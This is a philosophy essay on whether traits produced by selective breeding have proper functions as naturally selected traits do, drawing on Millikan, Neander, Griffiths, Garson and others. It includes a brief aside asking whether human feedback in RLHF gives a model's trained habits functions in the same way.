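# Do bred traits have proper functions, and does human feedback confer functions on AI models in the same way?

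## What a proper function is, and how breeding differs from natural selection

The proper function of a trait or device is what it is for, rather than whatever it happens to do. A can opener is for opening cans, even if its owner mostly uses it as a paperweight. Tools seem to have functions because somebody made them for a purpose. Nobody made the eye or the kidney, and many philosophers of biology hold that a bodily trait is for whichever of its past effects explains why natural selection favoured it. Bred animals and plants fall between these two cases. They grow, reproduce and inherit traits like any organism, but people chose which of them would have offspring, and did so for their own purposes.

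Darwin (1859), in *The Origin of Species*, mentions one such product of breeding: hens that keepers called "everlasting layers", which never want to sit. An ordinary hen lays a clutch, then stops laying and warms the eggs until they hatch, but an everlasting layer goes on laying. In the wild this would end her line, because no bird would warm her eggs. On a farm the keeper can put the eggs under another hen and breed from the chicks. The missing urge to sit could be for giving people more eggs or for giving the hen more descendants, though it gives her more descendants only because people like eggs. Darwin thought it remarkable that domestic breeds show adaptation to "man's use or fancy" and not to their own good, which leaves open whether "adaptation" means the same thing here as it does for a wild bird's wing.

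### Accident and malfunction

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. This is true even in the imaginary population that Sober (2010) discusses in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, where pumping and noise always occur together. Philosophers call the noise an accident, meaning an effect that isn't part of the heart's function, even though it is regular and can be useful to a doctor with a stethoscope.

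A trait also keeps its proper function when it can't perform it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989) points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it counts as defective. Likewise, if an everlasting layer falls ill and stops laying, her lack of broodiness no longer has its usual effect, but it keeps its function, if it ever had one.

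Millikan bases her case for a historical theory on items that fail to do what they are for. Words such as "heart", "can opener" and "mating display" group things by what they are for, and any member of such a group may be broken or malformed. If an item's function were simply something it can do now, the broken members would have no function and would not belong to the group. Appealing to what normal members do does not explain why the broken ones belong with them, and even a typical mating display may well attract no mate. Resemblance does not explain membership either. Driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, while a can opener built on a wholly new principle is a can opener even if it looks like no earlier one and never opens a can. Millikan argues that working and broken items belong to the same group because they share the right sort of history.

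If molecules drifting at random formed an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function on Millikan's view, because it has no history. Many readers dislike this consequence, but Millikan accepts it. She compares such a heart to fool's gold, which can deceive even people who know what "gold" means. Bred traits don't depend on how one judges this case, because they all have histories, which breeders often record. The doubt is whether a history that runs through human choice is the right kind to give them functions.

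### Wright, Millikan and Neander

On the selected-effects theory, a trait's proper function is the past effect that explains why traits of its type were selected. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, traces the modern debate to a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright and describes much of the later literature as refinement of Wright's idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the 1976 version of Wright's formula, on which the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. The hen easily meets both conditions, since her not sitting results in more eggs, and hens like her are there because not sitting has that result. Wright wanted the formula to fit tools as well as organs, and to make sense even when used by a biologist who believed that God designed the organs.

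A heart that cannot pump does not have pumping among its results, so it is hard to see how Wright can say that pumping is its function. His formula also counts too much as a function. If a man grips an electrified pole, the current running through him can stop him from letting go. His grip is then there because it lets the current through, so by the formula that is its function. Wright conceded the point and now requires the result to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect. This amendment raises a difficulty for bred traits, because a hen's refusal to sit on her eggs is a virtue for the keeper but would be a defect for the hen outside the farmyard.

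Millikan's definition drops the demand that the item itself produce the effect. She offers it as a rough statement of something that takes two chapters of her 1984 book, and it allows two routes to a proper function. The main route is copying, and it has three conditions:

- The item began as a copy of earlier items, or as a copy of a copy. (Millikan's word is "reproduction", and she defines it with care.)
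- The earlier items actually performed the function, in part because they had the properties that were passed on.
- The present item exists because of those performances, where "because" refers to ordinary causal history.

The other route covers things with no ancestors of their own. If a device has the function of bringing about some effect, and normally does so by producing a certain kind of item, the item takes on that function as a "derived proper function". According to Millikan's *Biofunctions*, artifacts that people make for a purpose have such functions, so a newly invented can opener can be for opening cans before it has opened any. The same essay puts a further restriction on copying, because each stage of a repeating cycle helps to bring about its own recurrence, and Millikan does not want every such stage to have a purpose. She requires the lineage to have survived because of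 a correlation between the trait and its effect. Intuitively, the trait must have won out over actual competitors.

Millikan insists that there is "no overlap at all" between Wright's analysis and hers. Wright allows that X may be there because it is true now that Xs result in Z, and she objects that he never explains how a truth about the present could cause anything to be so now. Encyclopedias and surveys still group the two analyses together, with some reason, since both explain a thing's presence by its effects. Wright and Millikan disagree about what "explain" means. On Millikan's reading, nothing about today's hen settles what her trait is for; earlier hens must in fact have kept laying and left descendants because they did.

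Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, writes for a narrower field, the functions that physiologists ascribe to parts of organisms. Her definition, taken clause by clause, makes an effect the proper function of an item X in an organism O when:

- items of X's type had that effect in the past;
- the effect contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors, meaning their own reproductive success together with their contribution to the reproduction of relatives;
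- this contribution caused selection of the genotype that X expresses, that is, of the genes behind the trait;
- the selection was natural selection.

The hen's trait meets Millikan's definition but may not meet Neander's. The hen's ancestors went on laying, keepers bred from them for that reason, and she exists as a result. Those facts are enough for Millikan's copying route; *Biofunctions* mentions natural selection only as the most familiar way of meeting the conditions. The trait may also satisfy Neander's clause about inclusive fitness, because hens that never sat left more descendants than their broody sisters when a keeper hatched the eggs. But Neander's last clause requires natural selection, so the trait has a proper function in Neander's sense only if human choice counts as part of the environment in which natural selection works.

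How much the words "natural selection" in Neander's definition matter for bred traits depends on what she was trying to do. Critics had complained that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without having heard of natural selection, so natural selection could not be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that she is not reporting what people have in mind. Her definition is like the chemist's statement that water is H2O, which was true long before anyone knew it. Neander defends conceptual analysis, but of experts' concepts. Amundson and Lauder explain in *Function without purpose* that, for her, the relevant question is how biologists implicitly understand the term. If so, the words "natural selection" reflect the usage of a profession that mostly studies wild traits, and someone who wants to extend her definition to poultry has to ask what biologists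 mean when they talk about poultry, which isn't necessary for extending Millikan's.

The broad reading of "selection" is also older than this debate. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, reports that the French philosopher of science argued at the start of the twentieth century that functions are selected effects, and that selection includes intelligent design as well as the evolutionary process. On that view, the theory would cover a breeder's choice.

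Domestication also raises the question of which period of selection determines a trait's function. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that were selected for flight, but flippers are not for flying, so several philosophers tie function to recent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related proposal by Neander and Alex Rosenberg, which is to follow a trait's lineage and divide it wherever selection for an effect starts or stops. The beginning of a breed seems a natural place for such a division. Selection favoured sitting on eggs among the wild ancestors of hens, but it favours not sitting in a flock of "everlasting layers", hens kept to lay without stopping to brood. Selection can continue even after every bird in the flock has the trait, by removing new mutations that would spoil it. Similarly, Darwin writes that once a race of plants is well established, seed-raisers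 stop picking out the best plants and simply pull up the "rogues", those that depart from the standard.

### A standard without a moral

Philosophers call proper functions "normative", but this implies less criticism than talk of failure and defect suggests. Millikan uses "normative" for any measure from which things can depart, such as a numerical average or the regularity behind a weather forecast. She took "proper" from the Latin *proprius*, meaning one's own. A proper function is a measure that a thing can fall short of, as a deaf ear does when it fails to hear. It differs from an average or a regularity because a trait can have a proper function that it usually fails to perform, as may be true of mating displays.

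A statement about a trait's function doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything unless we add a further premise, such as that diseased hearts should be treated. Supporters of the theory can agree with this. The point matters for bred traits because people want those traits to perform. A hen from an everlasting strain that turns broody departs from the standard of her breed and, as a separate matter, disappoints her keeper. Neither fact makes her a morally worse hen, and saying that her breed's trait is for laying does not endorse the breeding.

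### Selection of a trait and selection for an effect

All versions of the theory need a way to distinguish the effect that explains a trait's spread from the effects that came along with it. The standard tool is the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it, which he defines in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008). There is selection of a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection for a trait when having it causes its bearers to survive and reproduce better. There was selection of the heart's thumping, because animals with thumping hearts reproduced more than animals without hearts, but there was no selection for it, because the noise didn't help them survive or reproduce.

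Sober (1984), in *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory*, illustrates the point with a toy that belonged to his son. The toy is a closed cylinder containing plastic discs, one above another, with large holes in the top disc and smaller holes in each disc below. When someone puts in balls of several sizes and shakes the cylinder, the smallest fall through every disc to the bottom, the next smallest stop one level up, and so on. Balls of the same size are also the same colour, and the smallest are black. It is therefore equally correct to say that the small balls were selected and that the black balls were selected. But they reached the bottom only because of their size. A small pink ball would have fallen just as far, and a large black one would have stuck.

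In organisms, genes play the role of the matching colours by linking one trait to another. A single gene may have two effects on the body, which biologists call pleiotropy, or two genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. Either way, selection for one trait can also spread another that is useless or mildly harmful. The second trait is a by-product, because it spread only through its link to the selected one. Experiments can distinguish the selected trait from the by-product. Sober suggests asking how fit an animal would be if its heart pumped silently, and how fit if it thumped without pumping. With two linked genes, a laboratory can knock out one, then the other, then both.

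In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can favour one of two perfectly correlated traits over the other. They argued that only a mind or a law about selection could distinguish between the two, and that nature has neither. Sober answers that the traits can be distinguished by their causal roles, because whether a trait caused its bearers to reproduce is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. He seems right about this, and Fodor himself accepted that the mechanism of Sober's sorting toy determines what it sorts for.

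Breeding involves a mind, which Fodor complained was missing from natural selection. On Sober's definition, the breeder's thoughts affect what is selected for only by causing some property of the animals to determine which ones breed. Suppose that every good layer in a flock also has pale legs. If the keeper breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs, there is selection for laying, and pale legs are a by-product. If the keeper breeds from them because pale legs look smart, there is selection for pale legs, and the laying is a by-product, even though the two flocks may end up exactly alike. If a keeper means to choose good layers but actually judges them by their legs, there is still selection for pale legs.

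### Methodical and unconscious selection

Artificial selection, or selective breeding, is the change people cause in a population by choosing which individuals reproduce. Like natural selection, it works by accumulating small heritable differences over generations. In Darwin's account, nature supplies the variations and people add them up in directions useful to themselves. In the wild, a trait leads to more offspring by helping the animal feed, escape, mate or rear young, whereas on a farm it can do so by improving somebody's opinion of the animal. Selection on a farm is seldom purely artificial, however. Darwin notes that domestic animals that must find their own food for part of the year are also subject to natural selection.

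In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his later book on variation under domestication, Darwin distinguishes two ways people select. In methodical selection, a breeder sets out to change a breed according to a standard fixed in advance. Darwin's examples in *The Origin of Species* show how exacting this could be. In Saxony, graders laid merino sheep on a table and studied them closely three times, months apart, marking and classing them each time so that only the very best would breed. Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in pigeons in three years but needed six for the head and beak.

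In unconscious selection, people change a breed without planning to, by keeping the animals they value most and getting rid of the others. Darwin's example is a man who keeps pointers, the gun dogs that stand and face toward game. The man gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of his own, with no wish to alter the breed. Darwin thought that over centuries this would transform a breed as surely as methodical selection does. He also reports that two breeders, Buckley and Burgess, kept separate flocks of Leicester sheep from the same original stock for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either man of crossing in outside sheep. By the end the flocks looked like different varieties, which neither man could have expected or even wished for. Darwin attributes the difference to unconscious selection. Chance may also have contributed, since small flocks drift apart even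 when nobody favours one ram over another, and we cannot separate the two causes from his report.

As Darwin says, the line between the methods is not sharp. Anyone who keeps a fine animal will usually breed from it in the hope of getting more like it, and only the extreme cases are clearly distinct. The division still matters to anyone who traces a bred trait's function to the breeder's purpose, meaning what the breeder wanted the trait to do, whether or not it did. The Saxon graders had a purpose for the breed, but the keeper of pointers only liked good dogs, and Buckley and Burgess had no purpose that matched the difference between their flocks. Under Millikan's conditions for copying, these cases are alike, provided that some effect of the trait explains why animals with it were kept.

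Both methods, though, depend on people's thoughts, which is a serious limitation for supporters of teleosemantics. On this family of theories, what an inner state represents depends on its proper function. Supporters want to explain how thoughts come to be about things in the first place, so they cannot base the explanation on somebody else's thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the selection must therefore be non-intentional, but it need not be natural selection over evolutionary time, and learning or conditioning may be enough. A keeper's preference for good layers is a thought about hens, so a function that depends on it may be genuine and still be of no use in that explanation.

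Human preference now shapes AI models as well as livestock. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare or score a model's outputs, for instance two replies to the same question. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters prefer, and then use its scores to train the first model to produce outputs people like. This gives the model trained dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, such as a habit of apologising when a user objects. Unlike breeding, this process involves no reproduction, and it is not obvious that adjusting a single model counts as selection. Still, the raters' approval helps to explain why the model has the habit, much as the keeper's approval helps to explain why the hen never sits on her eggs. If approval can give the hen's trait a proper function, can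 it also give one to the model's habit? If so, does that function depend on the effect that won approval, or on what the people giving it hoped to get?

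## The view that breeding confers functions just as natural selection does

Foxes catch slow hares, and keepers eat hens that lay badly. In both cases, a trait spreads because one of its effects helps the animals that have it leave more offspring. On the selected-effects theory, this is enough to give the trait a proper function, so a hare's long legs are for running and an everlasting layer's lack of broodiness is for laying more eggs. Supporters of this view treat the breeder as part of the animals' environment, along with the weather, the food supply and the foxes. Minds play a part in wild selection too, since peahens prefer some trains to others, and biologists still say that a peacock's train is for attracting peahens. Anyone who denies that a farmer's preference can confer a function therefore has to identify some further difference between the farmer and the peahen.

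### The basset hound's ears

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, defends this view as part of an argument about tools. She argues that tools such as forks and phonographs get their functions from a history of selection, not from their makers' intentions, and she uses bred organisms as an intermediate case between tools and wild organisms. She calls bred organisms "bio-artifacts", meaning living things that people have deliberately and partly shaped through artificial selection.

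Eaton points out that the word "selection" suits breeding better than it suits nature. A breeder picks individuals out of a group, whereas in the wild nobody does the picking, and animals that compete badly leave fewer young. She also notes that variation in the wild is random, while breeders often plan it, and that breeding therefore changes a population faster and with a better chance of success. She considers these differences "of degree rather than of kind".

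Eaton's main example is the basset hound, whose ears are so long that little air circulates in them, making them prone to infection. According to Eaton, breeders originally wanted a dog for tracking small game, and long ears helped by trapping and holding scent. Americans stopped hunting with bassets long ago. Breeders still select for long ears, but they now want a mild, appealing dog, and the ears are a large part of the appeal. Eaton concludes that the ears' proper function has changed from trapping scent to looking cute. She describes them as "exapted", a biologists' term for a trait that selection favoured for one role and that has since taken on another. The new role counts as a proper function because breeders still select for it.

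Eaton offers no evidence that long ears trap scent. If they don't, breeders must first have kept them for some other effect. But her point depends only on the general pattern, in which a trait is first kept for one effect and later for another, and this also occurs in the wild. In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths (1993) uses Darwin's example of certain primates that first bared their teeth to prepare for attack and later also did so to express anger. In humans, only the expression remains. The infections don't count against Eaton's account either, because selection depends on how many descendants long-eared dogs had, and a trait can increase that number while making the dogs less comfortable.

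Eaton's claim about degree is less secure. Speed and chances of success do vary by degree, but someone who thinks the breeder's reasons are what matters will not care how fast breeding works. Eaton replies that makers' intentions never constitute functions, because a maker's goals could pass into an object only by something like magic. This reply is too quick, because a sheep can belong to a farmer without anything passing into the sheep, and a function might depend on somebody's goals in the same way. Her examples of accidents are more persuasive. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. Edison thought of the phonograph as a device for dictation, talking books and much else, and he resisted the musical use that made it successful. In each case people kept making the product because of something it did, though its maker had planned something else. Similarly, the keeper of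 pointers in Darwin's example improved the breed without planning to change it.

### Griffiths's definition on the farm

We can test the view in more detail with Griffiths's definition. F is a proper function of a trait, in a given type of system, if and only if a recent selective explanation of the trait's present, nonzero proportion must include F as a component of the trait's fitness. Each part of this definition applies to a flock of hens.

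Griffiths defines an animal's fitness as its capacity to survive and reproduce compared with its competitors, and a trait's fitness as the average number of offspring we should expect its bearers to have. These definitions don't restrict how the offspring come about, so the chicks that an everlasting layer has through foster mothers count in full. Her fitness depends on a keeper who provides the foster mothers, just as a white hare's fitness depends on snow.

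A component of fitness is an effect that raises fitness. The liver stores glycogen, secretes bile and houses liver flukes, but only storing glycogen and secreting bile help to explain why animals have livers. Similarly, to explain why so few hens in the flock are broody, we have to mention eggs, but not by-products such as pale legs. We'll also mention that the eggs pleased the keeper, so pleasing the keeper may be a function too. Naturally selected traits can likewise have more than one function. A heart pumps blood and so delivers oxygen, and both effects helped the animal's ancestors to survive.

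The definition refers to a trait's present proportion because Griffiths wants to allow traits that selection has made rarer to have functions. He criticises a version of Neander's definition that requires the genes behind a trait to have increased their share of the gene pool. His counterexample is a population of animals called Doves, which settle disputes by posturing and retreat from any serious attack. Hawks, which fight, then arrive and do well at first because they meet mostly Doves. As Hawks become common, they meet and injure one another more often, until the proportions of the two types stabilise. From then on, the Doves' behaviour persists because it protects them from injury. Preventing injury is therefore one of its functions, even though the behaviour acquired this function while Doves were becoming rarer.

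The same thing could happen on a farm where a keeper of everlasting layers needs a few broody hens as foster mothers. Broody hens are valuable there only while they are few, so the keeper reduces broodiness to one hen in twenty and then keeps it there. In this flock, broodiness has the function of hatching other hens' eggs. Griffiths's definition implies this, but the version of Neander's definition that he criticises does not, because the keeper's selection has only ever made the genes for broodiness rarer.

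"Recent" is the hardest part to apply. Griffiths needs it to exclude vestiges, traits such as the human appendix that have lost their former function. He counts a trait as a vestige relative to an old function once it has gone an "evolutionarily significant" period without contributing to fitness in that way. The period must be long enough that, given the population's size and the mutation rate, we would expect enough variants to arise for a useless trait to shrink.

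For a pedigree dog this could take a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that breeders produce 2,000 basset puppies a year and that one puppy in 100,000 carries a new mutation for shorter ears. One such puppy would be born every fifty years on average, so by this definition the ears might still be for trapping scent long after people stopped hunting with bassets. During that time the ears would have both the old function and the new one, whereas Eaton describes the new one as replacing the old. If ear length already varies a lot within the breed, the ears could shrink much sooner, and a definition based on the mutation rate would overstate how long the old function lasts. Griffiths also allows a trait to be a vestige in one population but not in another, so the ears of a pack that still hunts can be for trapping scent while those of identical dogs in a show kennel are not.

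### What the word "natural" would exclude

Griffiths criticises a version of Neander's definition that omits her requirement of natural selection, and most bred traits meet that version without further argument. But Neander includes the requirement in the abstract of the paper that contains the definition. With the requirement included, bred traits qualify only if "natural selection" is read broadly, to cover every case in which heritable differences cause differences in reproduction, whoever or whatever brings that about. On that reading, breeding is a special case of natural selection.

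On a strict reading, "natural" would exclude effects that spread a trait only because people chose it. The basset's ears and the hen's lack of broodiness would then have no proper function in Neander's sense. The hen's heart would still have one, because hens with bad hearts die young whatever the keeper prefers.

It is hard to say which human choices a strict reader should exclude. If a trait spread among our ancestors because people liked it in their partners, attracting partners would be an ordinary candidate for its function. Farmers also spare weeds whose seedlings they mistake for the crop, although no farmer wants the weeds to survive. A strict reader might exclude only choices meant to change the next generation, but that would readmit Darwin's unconscious selection. Strangely, it would also mean that if two kennels kept and mated exactly the same kinds of dogs for the same visible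 qualities, and only one owner planned to change the next generation, the dogs' traits would have functions only in the other owner's kennel.

Still, Neander is analysing biologists' concept of function, and biologists do contrast natural selection with artificial selection, which could be a reason to exclude bred traits. But Garson reports that one of Neander's reasons for treating artifacts separately from organisms is that a new artifact can have a function before anything of its type has performed it. Bred traits don't share this feature, so that reason doesn't support excluding them.

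Bred traits fit more easily into Millikan's theory. She means her definition to cover organs, learned behaviour, customs, words and artifacts, all in the same sense of "function". Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* quotes a passage from Millikan's 1984 book which holds that behaviours acquired through training with rewards have the direct proper function of producing the reward. On this view, when somebody trains a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, human choice helps to give the behaviour a function within the dog's lifetime. Anyone who accepts this can hardly deny that bred traits have functions just because a person decides which traits succeed.

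Philip Kitcher's 1993 essay "Function and Design" proposes a single account of function for organisms and artifacts, based on design. As Garson describes the proposal, natural selection and human invention are two kinds of design. A trait that a breeder planned and then selected for would count as designed in both ways. Garson objects that Kitcher never explains what the two kinds have in common, beyond alluding to Darwin's idea of design without a designer. Godfrey-Smith also resists Kitcher's use of design to unify accounts of function, but he is concerned with a different division. He wants to keep Wright's functions, which explain why a thing is there, separate from Robert Cummins's, which are the contributions that parts make to some capacity of a whole system. Those who think breeding confers functions just as natural selection does don't need Kitcher's proposal, because on their view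 selection is enough without a plan.

Griffiths treats pigeon breeders' choices as natural selection, though he adds a second function that depends on what the breeders believe. Garson's paper on Goblot contains the objection that seems most likely to threaten this view, but it doesn't mention breeding.

### Imagined advantages and real ones

Goblot believed that all purposiveness, intelligent or not, is a choice between possibilities. In natural selection, every possibility is actually tried, and the best one prevails. An intelligent designer, human or divine, judges the possibilities beforehand and tries them only in thought, which takes less time and effort. Goblot thought that both processes confer functions in the same sense, because both select something for an advantage.

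Garson replies that "selection for an advantage" has two meanings, since natural selection is driven by actual advantages and a designer is guided by expected ones. When Samuel Henshall invented the twist corkscrew in 1795, it was for opening wine bottles because he expected it to open them, although no twist corkscrew had yet done so. Garson concludes that selected-effects functions require an actual history in which things reproduced or persisted better than others because of the effect in question.

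Breeding usually provides such a history. A breeder chooses deliberately, but from actual animals and for what they have done. A keeper who breeds from an everlasting layer has already collected the hen's eggs, and the Saxon graders handled real fleeces. The first hen that failed to sit had a trait without a function, as did the first zebra with stripes, because selection had not yet favoured either trait. Failing to sit gained a function in the hen's descendants, which existed because she had gone on laying. In Goblot's terms, breeding is a trial of actual possibilities. We can therefore accept all of Garson's objection to Goblot and still hold that breeding confers functions.

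Garson's other work supports this conclusion, although his survey of selection processes that confer functions doesn't include breeding. The survey covers trial-and-error learning, in which a reward makes one behaviour more likely than the alternatives, and the immune system, which produces a vast number of different antibodies and then multiplies those that fit an invader. Garson also mentions stretches of DNA that copy themselves within the genome.

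Garson's most detailed example concerns synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a kitten is blind in one eye from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the good eye. But if a kitten is raised in the dark, it keeps the normal pattern, in which most cells respond to both eyes. If disuse alone eliminated connections, this kitten would lose them from both eyes. Garson infers that the connections compete, and that active ones drive out inactive ones. The surviving synapses have the function of passing on visual information, because that is why they survived.

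In all these processes, the members of a population differ, and some reproduce or persist better than others because of their differences. Hens in a managed flock easily fit this description, and unlike synapses, they reproduce in the ordinary way. Garson adds that his argument doesn't depend on how closely any of the processes resembles natural selection. This gives those who think breeding confers functions a better argument than Eaton's claim about degree, because they need only show that breeding fits the description, not how closely it otherwise resembles selection in the wild.

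Critics objected that Garson's description gives functions to too many things. If hard rocks outlast soft ones while tumbling down a hillside, their hardness explains why they are still there, but nobody thinks that hardness has a proper function. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) responds with a stricter account of populations. Members of a population must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects by using a common resource in ways that change one another's access to it. Rocks share no such resource, but hens share a keeper's limited food and places in the breeding pen, and a hen that wins a place leaves one fewer for the others. Two flocks whose owners never exchange birds would count as separate populations, so the same trait could have different functions in them.

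A sceptic might still compare the breeding pen to an imaginary machine that Garson takes from the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner. The machine copies any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they become more common, yet their smoothness seems to have no function. Garson can exclude the bearings if they don't compete for gaps. If they did compete, they would seem to satisfy his definition, and he would have to rely on biologists' usage, which ascribes proper functions to parts of organisms but not to inanimate objects other than artifacts. A hen's traits would qualify whether he relied on competition or on usage.

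In the same paper, Garson also addresses the worry that functions from breeding exist only in the breeder's mind. He wants functions to be as independent of minds as mass or gravity, but he accepts that some arise through selection that involves thought or consciousness, such as some sexual selection and what he calls "artifact selection". He argues that even these functions depend on the history of selection and not on anyone's current interests or values. On this account, the breeder's preference is one of the causes in that history. If Eaton is right about bassets, their ears once had the function of trapping scent, and that would still be true if everyone forgot that people had ever hunted with them.

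Garson's objection to Goblot does apply where breeders act on expectation alone. Suppose a breeder crosses two strains to get a combination of traits no dog has had. In the first litter, the combination is like Henshall's corkscrew, because the breeder has a use in mind for it but it has no record of success. It can acquire a proper function once the breeder keeps the puppies that have it and breeds from them because of what it does.

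A breeder's hopes may also go untested for generations, as when a family breeds guard dogs in a valley without burglars. No ancestor of these dogs ever drove off a burglar, so on the selected-effects theory none of their traits is for driving off burglars, whatever the family intends. If the family has always bred from the dogs that barked most at strangers, the dogs' wariness is for making them bark. Eaton's kitchen fire extinguisher has never put out a fire either, but it is for putting out fires because earlier extinguishers did so and people kept making them for that reason.

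## The view that a bred trait has two functions, one from biology and one from the breeder's purpose

Griffiths imagines breeders who select pigeons with long tails because they wrongly believe that a long tail makes a pigeon fly faster. Unlike the dogs in the valley without burglars, which never had occasion to do what their family wanted, these pigeons can't do what their breeders want. Griffiths concludes that the tail has two functions. Its artifact function, which depends on what people want it for, is to make the pigeon fly faster. Its biological function, which depends on effects that helped long-tailed birds reproduce, is to "fool people into thinking it is useful".

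### The argument for two functions

Griffiths gives the pigeon only a few lines, but the rest of his paper supplies the argument:

1. A proper function is an effect that explains, through some process of selection, why a thing is there.
2. Natural selection can favour a trait only because of something the trait actually does.
3. Long tails never made pigeons faster. They did convince breeders that they were useful, and the breeders therefore bred from long-tailed birds. Convincing breeders is therefore the tail's biological function.
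4. A designer also selects, but can choose among imagined alternatives according to how well each works in an imagined environment.
5. The designer's beliefs make up that environment. In the environment that the pigeon breeders imagine, long tails do make pigeons faster.
6. Speed is therefore the tail's artifact function.

Griffiths introduces imagined selection to extend his account to designed artifacts, and he then uses it to explain a harder case, the tapered tail of an old racing car. The car's designers added the tail to reduce drag, but their theory of drag was false, and neither this tail nor those of the earlier cars from which the design descended reduced drag. The tail still seems to be for reducing drag. Since Griffiths explains functions by selection, he needs a selection process that favored the tapered tail, and he locates it in the designer's mind. The designer imagines several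 shapes and picks the one that would work best if the theory were true. This process includes only shapes that the designer can think of. Maori canoe designers, for example, never had to compare their hulls with a winged keel, because nobody there had thought of one.

Some artifacts are selected through actual trials rather than imagined ones. Toolmakers may try various shapes over many generations and copy one more than the rest because it is better balanced, though none of them knows why it works better. Griffiths says the shape's function is to balance the tool, even if nobody ever intended that. He also holds that an intended use counts as a function only because being able to fulfil it makes people more likely to reproduce the artifact.

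Imagined selection doesn't seem to explain anything that the designer's belief doesn't already explain. The car has a tapered tail because somebody thought it would reduce drag. Saying that the tail won a contest in that person's mind only restates this in the language of selection. Garson's objection to Goblot, that expected advantages are not actual ones, applies here too. The philosopher Françoise Longy (2007), in *Artifacts and Organisms*, argues that an artifact's function is objective in the way an organ's is when it rests on a selected effect, but not when it rests on an intention. She rejects theories of artifacts that accept both kinds of function. Griffiths admits he has no single theory of proper functions. He thinks biological and artifact functions share a source, because both depend on how past performances contributed to reproduction, but he allows the performances to be imaginary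 for artifacts.

The pigeon is also a mixed case, because its breeders choose among real birds but only imagine that long tails make them faster. If they raced the birds and bred from the winners, long tails would bring no advantage, and selection would favour whatever does make pigeons fast, even if the breeders went on praising long tails. The tail has its odd pair of functions only while breeders judge birds by their tails without testing their speed.

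### Seedless grapes

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, holds that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifact functions at once. He asks what the biological and cultural functions of seedless grapes and suntans are. A tan's two functions are fairly easy to tell apart. Darker skin presumably protects the body from sunlight, but people may keep sunbathing because others admire the result.

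A cultural function in this sense is an effect that explains why people keep reproducing a thing or practice, whether or not anyone intends the effect. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of a totem pole, which strengthens a group's identity even though nobody consciously intends this.

VitisGen3's *Seedlessness in grapes* explains that grapevines can reproduce without seeds. Roots form at certain points along the stem, and where they touch soil they establish a new plant that is genetically identical to the old one. People have used this ability for thousands of years to copy vines they like. Growers helped the first seedless vine reproduce, which it might have struggled to do on its own.

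In a vineyard planted only from cuttings, a vine loses nothing by having no seeds, because no vine there reproduces by seed. Suppose the grower takes ten cuttings from an ordinary vine and forty from a seedless one, because customers prefer its fruit. If the same share of each takes root, the seedless vine leaves four times as many copies, all of them seedless. Seedlessness prevents the vine from reproducing by seed but helps it reproduce by cuttings. In the wild, sweet fruit attracts animals that spread the vine's seeds. Seedless fruit still attracts people, who spread the vine by taking cuttings.

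On the view that a bred trait has several functions, the biological function of seedlessness is to please people so that they take cuttings. Its artifact function is to spare eaters the nuisance of seeds, assuming growers want this. Its cultural function is whatever keeps people growing and buying the variety, which is probably also that it is pleasant to eat. The biological and cultural functions are hard to separate here because the plant reproduces through people's custom of taking cuttings.

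Seedless watermelons are a harder case because they have no seedless ancestors in the ordinary sense. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, points out that growers produce them each time by crossing two parent lines, both of which have seeds. She still thinks that seedlessness has a biological function, because earlier seedless melons pleased people, who then repeated the cross. She compares the melons to soldier ants, which do not breed but help their queen to produce more soldiers.

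Growers keep the two parent lines of seedless watermelons going because the offspring are popular, much as an ant colony's queen goes on reproducing because her soldiers defend her. This close parallel suggests that seedlessness has a biological function as well as an artifact function, even though growers' knowledge helps carry the trait from one crop to the next.

Longy also accepts that many living things have biological, cultural and artifact functions at the same time. In her abstract for the Konrad Lorenz Institute's 2006 workshop programme, *Comparative Philosophy of Technical Artifacts and Biological Organisms*, she infers that no rigorous classification can rest on the usual distinctions between natural and artifact functions or between selected and intended ones. She thinks it is a mistake to emphasise where functions come from, and wants to define them independently of their origins.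 In her chapter *How biological, cultural and intended functions combine*, she argues that artifacts don't fit neatly into the apparent division between functions that come from human intentions and functions that come from natural selection.

However, overlap alone doesn't show that a distinction is useless. Someone can be both an employee and a shareholder of the same company, but the roles are still different. The distinction would matter more if the functions of one trait could differ in content. The pigeon's tail is a better test of this than grapes, because the effect growers want from grapes is also the effect that spreads the vine.

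### Four cases

The table applies the two-function view to four cases, which differ in what the breeder believed and whether the trait did what the breeder wanted. The deep-chested dogs are an invented example of what Darwin called unconscious selection.

| Case | Example | Biological function | Artifact function |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | A keeper breeds from hens that never sit, because they lay more eggs | Laying more eggs, and so pleasing the keeper | Laying more eggs |
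| False belief | Breeders favour long-tailed pigeons because they think long tails make them faster | Convincing breeders that the birds are fast | Making the birds faster |
| No belief about the trait | An owner breeds from dogs that can hunt all day, and never notices that they have deep chests | Giving the dogs stamina | Giving the dogs stamina, or none if artifact functions require an intention |
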